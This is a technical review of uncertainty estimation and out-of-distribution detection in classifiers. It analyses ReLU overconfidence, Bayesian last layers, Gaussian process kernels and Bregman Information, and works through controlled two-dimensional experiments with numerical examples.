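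Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that, when several networks' predictions are averaged, four scores settle at fixed values as one input feature grows and the others stay fixed. The proof assumes that every logit depends on every feature in the outermost region each network reaches. The scores are the confidence of the averaged prediction, its entropy, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the mutual information. Mutual information measures disagreement between the networks, as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result applies to deep ensembles and to Monte Carlo dropout.

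Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which doesn't give the values at which the scores settle. The posterior variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel also settles at a fixed value far from the data, and it is a good score because that value is its maximum. An ensemble whose disagreement settled at a high value everywhere far from the data would be a good detector too. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how this value depends on the diversity of the networks.

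In the two-cluster example, the networks probably agree in most directions. Suppose that, far from the data, the boundaries of all five networks lie within five degrees of the vertical. The networks can then disagree only in a ten-degree wedge above the clusters and another below them. In any direction within the other 340 degrees, all five networks give the same answer with near certainty.

The variance of the logits can grow with distance from the training data even as the variance of the probabilities shrinks. Take three networks whose log-odds rise to the right by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per unit. At a distance of 20 the log-odds are 8, 10 and 12, and at 100 they are 40, 50 and 60. Their standard deviation grows from 1.6 to 8.2, while the three probabilities become practically identical. The ordinary variance of the logits therefore marks distant inputs even where the networks agree on the class.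 A generalised variance that weights logit differences by their effect on the probabilities would still shrink far from the data.

### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian network averages over a whole distribution of weights. The cheapest version does this only for the last layer and treats the rest of the network as a fixed function φ(x) that computes features. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the two-class case, with a Gaussian distribution over the last-layer weights that has mean μ and covariance Σ. The log-odds at x then have mean μ·φ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). A standard approximation gives the averaged probability as σ(z), with

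z = μ·φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)).

Along a ray, the features eventually grow in proportion to distance. The numerator and the square root do too, so z approaches a constant. By the theorem, the limiting confidence is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ)), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This bound is below 1 as long as λ is positive. A companion theorem gives a similar bound for a Gaussian distribution over all the weights.

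The bound can still be very close to 1. If the slope of the log-odds has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the limiting confidence is 0.83, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it is 0.9997. Nearly every network in the distribution gives a distant point a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is roughly the share of networks that predict the same class as the majority. In a narrow distribution, almost all of them do.

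A wider prior over the weights lowers confidence far from the training data, but it also lowers confidence on the training data itself. Kristiadi and colleagues set the width using a validation set of uniform noise, so their experiments do not rely on training data alone. With two classes, their last-layer method separated test images from noise multiplied by 100 with an AUROC between 0.936 and 0.998. With all ten handwritten digits and noise multiplied by 2,000, its mean confidence on the noise was 99.9% and its AUROC only 0.096, although the same method reached 1.000 on CIFAR10. The theorem covers only two classes, and the result on digits shows that its guarantee cannot be assumed to hold for ten.

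The same three researchers trace the problem to growth rates in a later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). The mean of the log-odds grows linearly with distance and the variance quadratically, so the standard deviation grows no faster than the mean. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLUs, placed further and further from the origin. Its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. Under the same kind of approximation, z then tends to zero and the probabilities become equal, for any number of classes. The addition leaves the mean log-odds unchanged and works on a network that is already trained.

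The table shows the confidence in the running example. The Gaussian slope has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the extra variance is one hundredth of the cube of the distance.

| Distance | Single network | Gaussian slope | Gaussian slope with extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
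| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Even with the extra variance, confidence is higher at 100 than at a perfectly ambiguous point, and higher at 10 than at the centre of the cluster. A larger constant would lower confidence sooner, but the theorem guarantees only its limiting value.

### Infinitely wide networks and their kernels

D'Angelo and Henning argue that these problems would remain even with exact Bayesian inference, and so do not come only from crude approximations. They give an example of a model class with only two functions, where exact inference can remove all uncertainty far from the data. A neural network can represent vastly more functions, so they ask whether this extra flexibility is enough to preserve uncertainty there.

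They answer with a case in which exact inference is possible. If the weights of a network have suitable independent random values, the network's output approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. The type of unit determines the kernel. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, without constants and with a convenient scaling, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π,

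where θ is the angle between x and x′ as seen from the origin. This kernel differs from the RBF kernel in two ways that matter here. The prior variance K(x, x) is ‖x‖², so it isn't the same everywhere. And the similarity depends on angles and lengths, so it doesn't fall as two points move apart in the same direction.

Suppose we fit the model to the value +1 at the orange centre, two units to the right of the origin, with a noise variance of 0.1. The variance of the model's prediction there falls from 4 to 0.098. Fifty units to the right of the origin, it falls from 2,500 to 61. The predicted mean is 0.98 at the first point and 24 at the second, which is 3.1 standard deviations above zero in both cases. About 99.9% of the plausible functions are therefore positive at fifty units, and a classifier that averaged over them would give orange a probability close to 1. With an RBF kernel, the mean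 at fifty units would have returned to zero, and half the functions would be positive there.

So being a Gaussian process is not enough to make confidence fall far from the data. The kernel has to make distant points dissimilar.

The variance itself rises at fifty units and would flag that point, but it is less trustworthy close to the data. A point 0.3 units above the origin is about two units from the only observation, yet its posterior variance is 0.08, lower than at the observation itself, because the prior variance is low near the origin. According to D'Angelo and Henning, the variance under this kernel can't be read as an estimate of where the data lie, because the prior variance is uneven and the kernel has no link to distance. When they trained ReLU networks on two concentric rings of points, uncertainty was not high in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings.

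Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning also sampled the weights of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that approximates the exact posterior much more closely than a single Gaussian does. At moderate widths, the uncertainty maps already resembled those of the infinite networks, and the same was true in a two-class version of the task. Approximate inference is therefore unlikely to be the cause, at least in two dimensions, though this conclusion rests on comparing plots rather than on a proof.

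Different hidden units can give a better kernel. If the units compute cosines, the kernel is the sum of a constant, an RBF term in the distance between x and x′, and an RBF term in the distance between x and the mirror image of x′. The mirror-image term quickly vanishes away from the origin, and the posterior variance then behaves much as it does with an ordinary RBF kernel.

Networks with RBF units are a more awkward exception. Each unit responds to inputs near its own centre. If the centres have a Gaussian distribution around the origin, few units respond to a distant input, so even the prior variance shrinks there, and D'Angelo and Henning's plots show uncertainty declining towards the edge. Spreading the centres more widely moves this decline further out. Far from the data, the confidence of an RBF network is a safer guide than its variance. Hein and colleagues prove that, if the network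 has a centre at each training point and no constant term, every class probability approaches 1/K far from the data, where K is the number of classes. With γ = 2, two classes and weights whose differences add up to 100, the probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at any input more than about 2.1 units from every training point.

Finally, D'Angelo and Henning claim that good predictions and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict. Their evidence is a comparison of a periodic kernel with an RBF kernel on repeating data, in which the periodic kernel predicted better but gave no sign of where the training data ended. They explain the conflict using a bound on prediction error with two parts, the error on the training data and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A prior that already favours the right kind of function keeps the divergence small, but high uncertainty away from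 the data needs a prior that allows many different continuations.

One synthetic example shows that the conflict can occur, but not that it usually does. In D'Angelo and Henning's tests on pairs of handwritten digits, RBF-like kernels gave the best accuracy but were no better than the others at detecting OOD images. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to distances between raw pixels, which are a poor measure of whether an image resembles the training data. Some images of clothing were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no length-scale could separate them.

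### Training on noise

Adding training data can constrain a network far from its original data. Hein and colleagues add noise images during training and penalise high confidence on them. Half of these images are random pixels and half are training images with their pixels shuffled, and all are blurred to look less like static. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalises that one.

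On CIFAR10, ACET cut the mean confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, and the error on test images fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR10 images from photographs of house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. For CIFAR100, whose small photographs resemble those of CIFAR10 but show other classes, it went from 0.856 to 0.852. Training on noise helped the network detect inputs that resemble noise in some respect, but it made almost no difference for photographs similar to the training images.

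The theorem still applies because the trained network is still a ReLU network. For CIFAR10, noise had to grow by a median factor of 45.3 before the network was 99.9% confident, up from 8.1. For digits, the factor rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, so the network effectively never became that confident, but for CIFAR100 it stayed at 9.9.

### Adding an extra class

Another approach adds a class for "none of these" and trains it on unrelated images. With an ordinary linear logit, this class has no special status in the theorem, and far from the data any class may win. Rashid and colleagues therefore give it the logit

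w·G(x)² + b,

where G(x) contains the network's last-layer features, the square applies to each feature separately, and every weight in w is positive. If the features grow with distance, the extra logit grows quadratically and the others only linearly.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network, no original class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit, though this still allows a limit of 0.99. For a ReLU network whose features keep growing, they prove the stronger result that the extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction. This result does not apply where all the features become constant, as they do to the left of −1 in the small network above.

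The distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable depends on training. Suppose one feature, x, is the distance to the right, the blue logit is 0, the orange logit is 0.5x and the extra logit is 0.01x² − 3. Orange is the most probable class until x is about 55, and at 50 it still has a probability of 0.95. If the coefficient of x² is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the extra class becomes the most probable at about 14. The proof holds for either coefficient, so the network has to learn the value from the auxiliary images, of which Rashid and colleagues used 300,000.

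In their measurements, the squared logit made detection reliable far from the training data, but almost all of the improvement on realistic images came from training on auxiliary images as examples to reject. On noise scaled by 10,000, their method had an FPR95 of 0% for all five training sets, while ordinary networks had at least 99.4%. Results for a "none" class with a linear logit varied widely between runs, and it failed almost completely in some tests. On ordinary OOD images, with CIFAR10 as the training set, the average FPR95 was 51.1% for an ordinary network, 6.0% with the squared logit and 5.7% with the linear one.

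## The toy experiment that compared eight classifiers across training sets

Theoretical results describe the limiting behaviour of one model at a time, often too far from the data to show on a plot. In *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Gruber and Buettner (2023) compared eight kinds of classifier on the same two-dimensional tasks. They refitted each one on 64 fresh training sets and plotted how much its logits varied between fits at every location. They concluded that SVMs and Gaussian processes can indicate where the training data end, while other models, such as nearest neighbours, show only the direction of the boundary between the classes. But in the SVM and Gaussian process plots, this variation is low outside the data, and the paper's detection procedure treats high values as the warning.

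### Bregman Information

The score is Bregman Information, which for a random quantity z and a convex function φ (one that curves upwards) is

B[z] = E[φ(z)] − φ(E[z]),

where E stands for the average. Here z is the classifier's output at one fixed input, and it is random because the training set is. If φ is the square, B is the ordinary variance. For classification, φ is the log-sum-exp of the logits, ln(Σ exp(zₖ)). With two classes, this reduces to the softplus of the log-odds, φ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ).

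Suppose half the fits give an input log-odds of +1 and the other half −1. The softplus values are 1.313 and 0.313, which average 0.813. The softplus of the average log-odds, zero, is 0.693, so the Bregman Information is the difference, 0.12. For log-odds of +4 and −4 it is 1.33. It is 0 when every fit gives the same log-odds, whatever their value.

Softplus is almost flat for very negative log-odds and almost a straight line for very positive ones, and variation in the log-odds adds nothing to the score where the function is straight. Log-odds of 6 and 14 are as far apart as −4 and +4, but their Bregman Information is only 0.001, because both mean near-certainty about the same class. For small variations, the score is roughly half the variance of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class, so it responds most strongly to variation near the boundary,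 where p is one half.

Gruber and Buettner chose this measure because it is the variance term of the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the correct class. Their decomposition of the average log-loss at an input is

E[−ln p̂(Y)] = H(Q) + B[z] + d(Q, E[z]).

Q is the true distribution of the label Y at that input, and p̂(Y) is the predicted probability of the label that occurs. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the noise that no classifier can avoid. The last term is the bias, a divergence between Q and the prediction from the averaged logits. If both classes are equally likely and the log-odds are +1 or −1, the average loss is 0.813, of which 0.693 is noise and 0.120 is Bregman Information, and the bias is zero.

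The bias term matters a great deal for models that return to a constant far from their data. Suppose a Gaussian process predicts log-odds of 0 for a distant input in every fit, and the true probability of orange there is 0.9. The loss is 0.693, of which 0.325 is noise and 0.368 is bias. The Bregman Information is 0 because the prediction is the same in every fit. All the loss caused by having no data there is in the bias, which nobody can compute without knowing the true probabilities.

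In the Delft master's thesis *Point prediction uncertainty*, Zhang (2025) makes the same distinction with two points whose predictions are equally stable between fits, one close to the training data and the other far away. Zhang counts the lack of information at the distant point as bias and uses other methods to measure it.

### The eight classifiers and their settings

Gruber and Buettner present one task in the body of their paper and two more in an appendix, one with a closed, circular boundary and one with a linear shape. Each training set has 300 points, and they measure accuracy on another 200. Because the tasks are simulated, they could generate new training sets freely. They used 64, which they consider enough to closely approximate the true Bregman Information.

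The classifiers and their settings are:

| Classifier | Setting |
|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | k = 5 |
| SVM | RBF kernel with γ = 2, and C = 1, which sets the penalty for misfitting training points |
| Gaussian process | RBF kernel |
| Decision tree | Default settings |
| Random forest | Ten trees, each grown on a random resample of the data |
| XGBoost | Ten trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before |
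| Naive Bayes | A separate bell curve for each feature within each class |
| Neural network | One hidden layer of 100 units |

The neural network uses early stopping. It trains on 210 points, 70% of the training set, and stops when its performance on the other 30% no longer improves. For the other models, Gruber and Buettner kept the remaining settings at the defaults of scikit-learn, a standard software library.

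Gruber and Buettner do not explain how they got logits from models that produce votes or proportions. This matters for nearest neighbours, where a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds. Suppose a location gets a unanimous vote for blue in half the fits and for orange in the other half. Limiting probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 gives a Bregman Information of 2.8, but limiting them to within a millionth of 0 and 1 gives 6.2. Zhang repeated the comparison on a circular task and found that the range of values differed widely between models. The shape of each map is therefore informative, but its values cannot be compared with another model's.

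### The pattern for each family

Most of the classifiers have high Bregman Information along the boundary between the classes, but they differ where that boundary extends beyond the training data.

For the SVM and the Gaussian process, high values occur only close to the training data. For nearest neighbours and the tree-based models, a narrow strip of high values follows the boundary into regions without data. Nearest neighbours produce this strip because, far from the data, a new training set can reverse the vote only near the extended boundary. A decision tree's predictions far from the data change only where a new training set moves the edge of an outermost region or changes that region's majority class.

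For the neural network and naive Bayes, the values along the boundary rise with distance from the data. Naive Bayes also has a source of variation that the plots may be too small to show. Its log-odds include a squared term for each feature, with a coefficient that depends on the difference between the two classes' estimated spreads. Suppose the blue and orange clusters each have 150 points and a standard deviation of one unit, and are centred two units to either side of the origin. The true coefficient is then zero, but its estimate varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

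At fifty units to the right, the average log-odds are about 200 in favour of orange, and the squared term alone gives them a standard deviation of about 205. Roughly one fit in six therefore labels that point blue. Further out, the squared term dominates in almost every direction, and the Bregman Information grows with the square of the distance. A rule that flags high Bregman Information would therefore eventually flag almost every distant point for naive Bayes, the opposite of what happens for a Gaussian process. This calculation depends on the two classes having equal true spreads. If one class is really wider, the fits agree in assigning distant points to that class.

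Zhang repeated the experiment with the same eight kinds of classifier, 500 training points and 64 training sets. Again, high values mostly followed the boundary. The Gaussian process was the only model whose class probability approached one half outside the data, while most of the others confidently assigned distant points to the same class.

### Whether a high or a low value is the warning

Far from the training data, an SVM or Gaussian process with an RBF kernel predicts nearly the same constant in every fit, so its Bregman Information falls. For example, if a Gaussian process's log-odds at the edge of the data average zero across fits with a standard deviation of 1, its Bregman Information there is 0.11. If the log-odds shrink in proportion to the kernel, the Bregman Information drops to about 0.002 two length-scales beyond the edge and 0.00002 at three.

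The SVM's constant changes slightly between training sets, so its score settles slightly above zero. When the log-odds average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is about 0.004.

Gruber and Buettner's detection procedure assumes that OOD inputs generally have high Bregman Information. It computes the Bregman Information of every input in a validation set, takes a quantile of these values as the threshold, and labels any input above the threshold as OOD. With a Gaussian process, every sufficiently distant point would fall below the threshold, so the procedure would accept it. AUROC would approach 0, and FPR95 would approach 100%.

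This is a derivation rather than an experimental result, since Gruber and Buettner applied the procedure only to neural networks on images. It agrees with their description of the toy plots, which says the uncertainty of the two RBF models is restricted to an area close to the training data. It also agrees with Zhang's observation about the Gaussian process, since fits that all give a probability of one half have no Bregman Information.

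The function in the released code, *Uncertainty Estimates via BVD* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023), subtracts the log-sum-exp of the average logits from the average log-sum-exp. It returns zero when the logits are identical and a larger number the more they vary. Gruber and Buettner note that it differs slightly from the code they used in the experiments. One sentence in the paper's appendix reads "higher BI means lower uncertainty", which is probably a mistake because it contradicts both the formula and the procedure.

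Reversing the rule, so that low scores are the warning, would work for a Gaussian process far enough from the training data. It would be less reliable near the edge because the score is also low in the middle of a cluster, where all fits confidently agree on the class. If the log-odds there average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the score is about 0.002, the same as at two length-scales beyond the edge in the example above. The reversed rule would also need many training sets, while the posterior variance gives the same warning after a single fit.

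Reversing the rule might not work for the SVM at any distance. In the example, its score is 0.004 far from the data and 0.002 in the middle of the cluster, so the reversed rule would reject the point in the cluster first.

For a Gaussian process, low Bregman Information and a class probability near one half can't be used together to distinguish a region where ample data show that the classes overlap from a region with no data. Requiring a probability near one half would exclude only places such as the middle of a cluster. When Zhang increased the training set to 10,000 points, a dark ring of low Bregman Information appeared along part of the boundary, where the probabilities settled near one half. With that much data, the fits consistently showed an even mix of classes there. A Gaussian process with no data also gives a stable probability of one half.

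So it is fair to say that the SVM and Gaussian process plots show where the data end, but a viewer sees the whole outline of the high region, while a detector has only one number for one input. The table gives the direction for each family. Its last column assumes an input far from the data and a detector that flags high values.

| Family | Bregman Information far from the data | Result of flagging high values |
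|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with an RBF kernel | Approaches 0 | Accepts all such inputs |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | Settles at a constant, usually small | Usually accepts all such inputs |
| Nearest neighbours and tree-based models | High in strips along the extended boundary, near 0 elsewhere | Flags only the strips |
| Neural network | Grows quickly along the extended boundary, very small in most other directions | Flags a wedge around the boundary |
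| Naive Bayes, classes with equal spreads | Eventually grows in almost every direction | Eventually flags nearly all such inputs |

The behaviour of the Gaussian process is also relevant to a later interpretation of the score. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2023 paper, treats Bregman Information as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the prediction as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Two maps for a neural network on a toy task show aleatoric uncertainty where the classes overlap and epistemic uncertainty where there are no data.

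This interpretation gives the wrong answer for a Gaussian process far from its data. The entropy there is at its maximum and the Bregman Information is zero, so all the uncertainty would count as aleatoric, even though it comes only from a lack of data. Gruber supports the interpretation with a theorem that the Bregman Information of an average of n independent predictions tends to zero as n grows, and likens n to the amount of data. This makes it plausible that the score falls as data accumulate, but doesn't show that the score is high where there are no data. Gruber does caution that whether the approximation is appropriate in complex settings depends on the model.

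### Why the neural network's score grows along the boundary

In all but a few directions, the log-odds of a network with ReLU units eventually grow in proportion to distance, and so do the differences between fits. If the log-odds at distance r are normally distributed across training sets with standard deviation sr, the Bregman Information grows as about 0.40sr on the extended boundary, where their mean is zero. In a direction where the mean is two standard deviations from zero, it grows as 0.0085sr, about 47 times more slowly.

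The difference arises because softplus, seen from far away, is zero for negative log-odds and a straight line for positive ones. Only fits that put the point on the minority side of the boundary then add to the score, in proportion to how far over they put it. If the mean is m standard deviations from zero, the growth rate is

s × (n(m) − m·q(m)),

where n(m) is the height of the standard bell curve at m and q(m) is the share of the curve beyond m. At m = 2, only 2.3% of fits are on the minority side.

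For the two clusters, suppose each fit's log-odds are a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The weight on horizontal position averages 0.5, the weight on vertical position averages zero, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero at about 24 degrees from the vertical. The Bregman Information in three directions is:

| Distance from the origin | Straight up, along the boundary | 24 degrees from the vertical | To the right |
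|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 0.85 | 0.000005 |

To the right, the score is lower at distances of 20 and 100 than at the centre of the orange cluster. It eventually grows again, but far too slowly to be useful. A threshold of 0.07 would flag about a quarter of directions at a distance of 20, and hardly more at 100. Moving an unfamiliar point five times further away therefore makes it much easier to detect near the extended boundary, but makes almost no difference elsewhere.

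Gruber and Buettner hope that this limitation matters less for images. They suggest that if most inputs lie near the boundary and the boundary is "open" in many directions, leaving the data would usually mean moving along the boundary. The example's geometry partly supports this. With 1,000 coordinates instead of two, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that separates the classes. The mean log-odds would typically grow by about 0.016 per unit of distance, well below the standard deviation of 0.1, so the score would rise in nearly all random directions. But real unfamiliar images don't differ from the training images in random directions, and a difference that resembles one of the classes would still produce agreement.

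### The network's low values at the boundary

In their appendix, Gruber and Buettner report that, contrary to their expectations, the network's Bregman Information near the data was lowest around the boundary and higher in some areas with many training points from a single class. The highest values still occurred where the boundary continued beyond the data.

Their tentative explanation is that gradient descent on the log-loss needs points from both classes to settle the log-odds. Near the boundary, blue and orange points pull the log-odds in opposite directions and hold them in place. Where all the points are orange, higher log-odds always reduce the loss, so there is no natural value at which to stop. They did not test this hypothesis.

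In the score's definition, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.045 where the log-odds are 3. For the score to be higher inside the cluster, the log-odds there must therefore vary more than twice as much as at the boundary. Networks that agree on the boundary's position but not on its steepness could produce this pattern. For example, if every log-odds value in half the fits is three times as large as in the other half, the score is zero on the boundary, 0.054 where the two values are 1 and 3, and 0.022 where they are 3 and 9.

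Early stopping could produce such differences in steepness, because each fit stops at a point that depends on its own 90 held-out examples. If so, the low values come partly from the training procedure, and training every network for the same number of steps should weaken the pattern.

Zhang's results suggest that the pattern isn't universal. With 500 points and compact classes on the circular task, a neural network's Bregman Information was high mainly at the boundary. With 10,000 points, the ring of low values appeared, with rings of higher values on both sides. This is what one would expect if more data determined the boundary's position before its steepness.

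Zhang also varied the two circular classes. The area of high values grew when the classes moved further apart, widening the gap between them, and when each class became more spread out, increasing their overlap. A high value from a network can therefore come from an empty gap or a crowded overlap, the two situations that an OOD detector most needs to distinguish.

### Estimating the score from one training set

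Outside a simulation there is usually only one training set, so the variation between fits has to be approximated. Gruber and Buettner tried three ways of doing this for the neural network and compared each with the value from 64 real training sets. They trained a deep ensemble of 64 networks on the same data, used bootstrapping to create new training sets by drawing points from the original with replacement, and used Monte Carlo dropout with 5,000 predictions. Based on the plots, they consider deep ensembles and bootstrapping practical approximations. They also plot the dropout results but don't assess them separately.

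A deep ensemble can't capture all of the variation, because its networks share one training set. Gruber and Buettner prove that Bregman Information, like variance, is the sum of the average variation among networks trained on the same data and how much the average network varies between training sets.

Suppose networks trained on one data set give an input log-odds of 1 and 3, and networks trained on another give −1 and −3. The total is 0.49, of which 0.05 comes from differences within each data set and 0.43 from the difference between them. An ensemble trained on only one data set would capture just the 0.05, so it would not show that training on the other would have reversed the prediction.

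A deep ensemble of nearest-neighbour classifiers would show no disagreement anywhere, since refitting the same data gives the same model. The same is true of an SVM's decision function and of a Gaussian process with fixed kernel settings. Bootstrapping varies the training data, and Zhang tested it with 500 points on nearest neighbours, a Gaussian process, XGBoost and a neural network. The maps were rougher than those from fresh training sets, but their patterns and ranges were similar. The neural network's maps matched more closely when the classes overlapped little and when the training set was larger.

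However, bootstrapping doesn't change the direction of the signal for the RBF models. Every resample contains only points from the original training set, so a distant input's similarities to them are still practically zero.

Small ensembles also underestimate the score, as Gruber and Buettner acknowledge. As a rough guide, for ordinary variance the average squared deviation from the sample mean is too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or about 2% with 64 models and 10% with ten. The underestimate is harmless if the same ensemble scores both the validation inputs and the new ones, but it is another reason not to compare values from different methods.

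### Kernel width and the missing detection rates

The contrast between the SVM and the neural network depends on γ, for which Gruber and Buettner used only one value. With γ = 2, similarity is almost zero two units from a training point, so the SVM's score can return to its constant within the plotted region, which extends only slightly beyond the data. With γ = 0.02, similarity would still be 0.92 at two units and 0.135 at ten. The SVM's high values could then continue along the boundary past the edge of the plot, much like the neural network's, even though its score would still approach a constant far from the data.

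The Gaussian process's visible edge depends in the same way on its length-scale, which scikit-learn by default refits to the labels of each training set. The experiment uses three tasks and one setting for each classifier, and doesn't vary the kernel. It therefore shows that RBF models can have a visible edge close to their data, but not how often this would happen when users choose the kernel for accuracy.

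Gruber and Buettner also reported no AUROC or FPR95 for the toy tasks, and neither can be reliably judged from the area of high values on a plot. In the linear example above, the score rises more than seventyfold along the boundary as distance increases from 2 to 20, which would stand out on any plot. But if OOD inputs were spread evenly around a circle of radius 20, a threshold of 0.07 would still miss about three-quarters of them.

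## Other controlled experiments in two dimensions

Gruber and Buettner's plots show how much predictions change between training sets, but not scores at a known distance from the data. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) fitted each model to one training set at a time and computed its uncertainty at points well outside that set.

### Two classes around the origin

In this experiment, points of both classes lie in every direction from the origin. The classes differ only in their distance from it, which follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. The average distance is 10 for one class and 18 for the other in dataset A, and 6 and 12 in dataset B. The classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. Because Grefsrud and colleagues chose the distributions, they knew the true probability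 of each class at every location.

The experiments used between 250 and 10,000 training points and two sets of OOD inputs, one at distances of 80 to 120 from the origin and the other at 700 to 1,000. Even a training set of 10,000 points would contain, on average, less than one point beyond 80.

The score is the standard deviation of the class probability across plausible versions of the model, and a high value is supposed to mark unfamiliar input. For scale, it is 0.29 when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The six methods produce the spread in different ways:

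| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Twenty networks trained from different random starts |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | The same, with an extra training term that pulls half the networks towards each class |
| Evidential deep learning | One network that outputs a whole distribution over class probabilities |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 200 predictions from one network with random units switched off |
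| Gaussian process with an RBF kernel | 1,000 draws of the latent function's value at the input |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Many versions of a density model that describes inputs and labels together as a sum of bell curves |

The networks have three hidden layers of 200 ReLUs.

Where training points were plentiful, all six methods came reasonably close to the true probabilities. Outside the data, nearly all the networks gave one class a probability close to 1 with a standard deviation close to 0, at both distances and for every training-set size. The two exceptions were both on dataset A. Evidential learning produced noisy probabilities around 0.9, and the ensemble trained on 5,000 points had erratic uncertainties because its members diverged. The Gaussian process gave a probability of about one half and a high standard deviation outside the data.

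The networks' extreme probabilities and low uncertainty are a single failure, because probabilities that average p can't have a standard deviation above √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.03 when p is 0.999. A method that is nearly certain of a class on average therefore can't show much disagreement.

The ReLU theorem explains why each network's predictions become certain, but not why all twenty networks predict the same class. They probably do so because the boundary here is a closed curve. Unlike the boundary between two clusters, it doesn't extend beyond the data, so networks can't disagree about where it goes there. This makes the task especially hard for ensembles. The conflictual loss doesn't help, because its extra term applies only at the training points.

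Grefsrud and colleagues also searched over network size, learning rate and the settings specific to each method. Some settings gave higher uncertainty on OOD inputs, but mostly in networks that classified familiar inputs badly. They warn against generalising beyond their datasets.

### Calibration and caution

The networks' certainty was sometimes justified. In the outer part of dataset B's test data, their probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly, while those of the Gaussian process and the mixture model were too close to one half. A user comparing calibration there would have preferred the networks.

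Grefsrud and colleagues explain the conflict with a much simpler classifier, one that counts labels. If s of N observations belong to class 1, the estimated probability of class 1 is

(s + α) / (N + 2α),

where α sets how strongly the estimate leans towards one half. With α = 0 the estimate is right on average, but a single observation of class 1 gives a probability of 1 with no variance at all. With α = 1 that observation gives two-thirds, and no observations give one half. When 800 of 1,000 observations belong to class 1, the two choices give 0.800 and 0.799, so good calibration among plentiful data is compatible with either. An estimate can't be unbiased everywhere and also return to one half where there are no data.

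Grefsrud and colleagues mention that the networks could be described as models with α = 0, but they distrust this description because nothing in the networks' training specifies such a prior.

### Tanh units and the mixture model

Since the theorem concerns ReLUs, Grefsrud and colleagues repeated the experiment with tanh units, which level off for large inputs. Far from the data, the probabilities settled around 0.8 instead of 1, and the uncertainties were no longer zero. On dataset B, with at least 1,000 training points, the uncertainty of both kinds of ensemble rose clearly with distance, but on the nearer OOD inputs it stayed well below the Gaussian process's. On dataset A, neither ensemble showed a distinct rise. Evidential learning did, but its values varied wildly with direction.

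The mixture model's uncertainty on OOD inputs was high, and with few training points its class probability for these inputs was near one half. As the training set grew, the probability drifted towards 1, although the model's prior should have held it at one half where there were no data.

The model gets a class probability by dividing one class's density by the sum of both. Far from the data, both densities are tiny, but their ratio can still be extreme. For example, densities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵ give a probability of 0.999, so a small error in the tails can decide the result. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from numerical error or a flaw in the underlying framework. It persisted when they changed the prior, and their checks on the sampling procedure found no problems.

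The sum of the two densities should be a better score than their ratio, because the sum is tiny far from the data, whichever class the ratio favours. The experiment didn't test the sum, but Grefsrud and colleagues suggest density estimation as an obvious choice for warning about out-of-distribution inputs.

### When the Gaussian process loses its uncertainty

In a further test, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so that either label was equally likely at every location. The Gaussian process still correctly predicted a probability of one half everywhere. But as they added training points, its uncertainty fell almost to zero everywhere, including far from the data.

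The cause is a second kernel setting, the output variance v. In practice, users multiply the RBF kernel by v, which sets how far the latent function typically is from zero. Far from the data, the latent value has mean 0 and variance v, so the uncertainty there depends only on v. The software fits both v and the length-scale to the labels.

On dataset A, the fitted output variance fell from 1.97 with 250 training points to 1.09 with 10,000, which lowered the standard deviation of the class probability far from the data from about 0.26 to 0.21. On dataset B, the variance fell only from 1.87 to 1.63. These changes are modest, but they show that labels near the origin can alter the uncertainty at a distance of 1,000.

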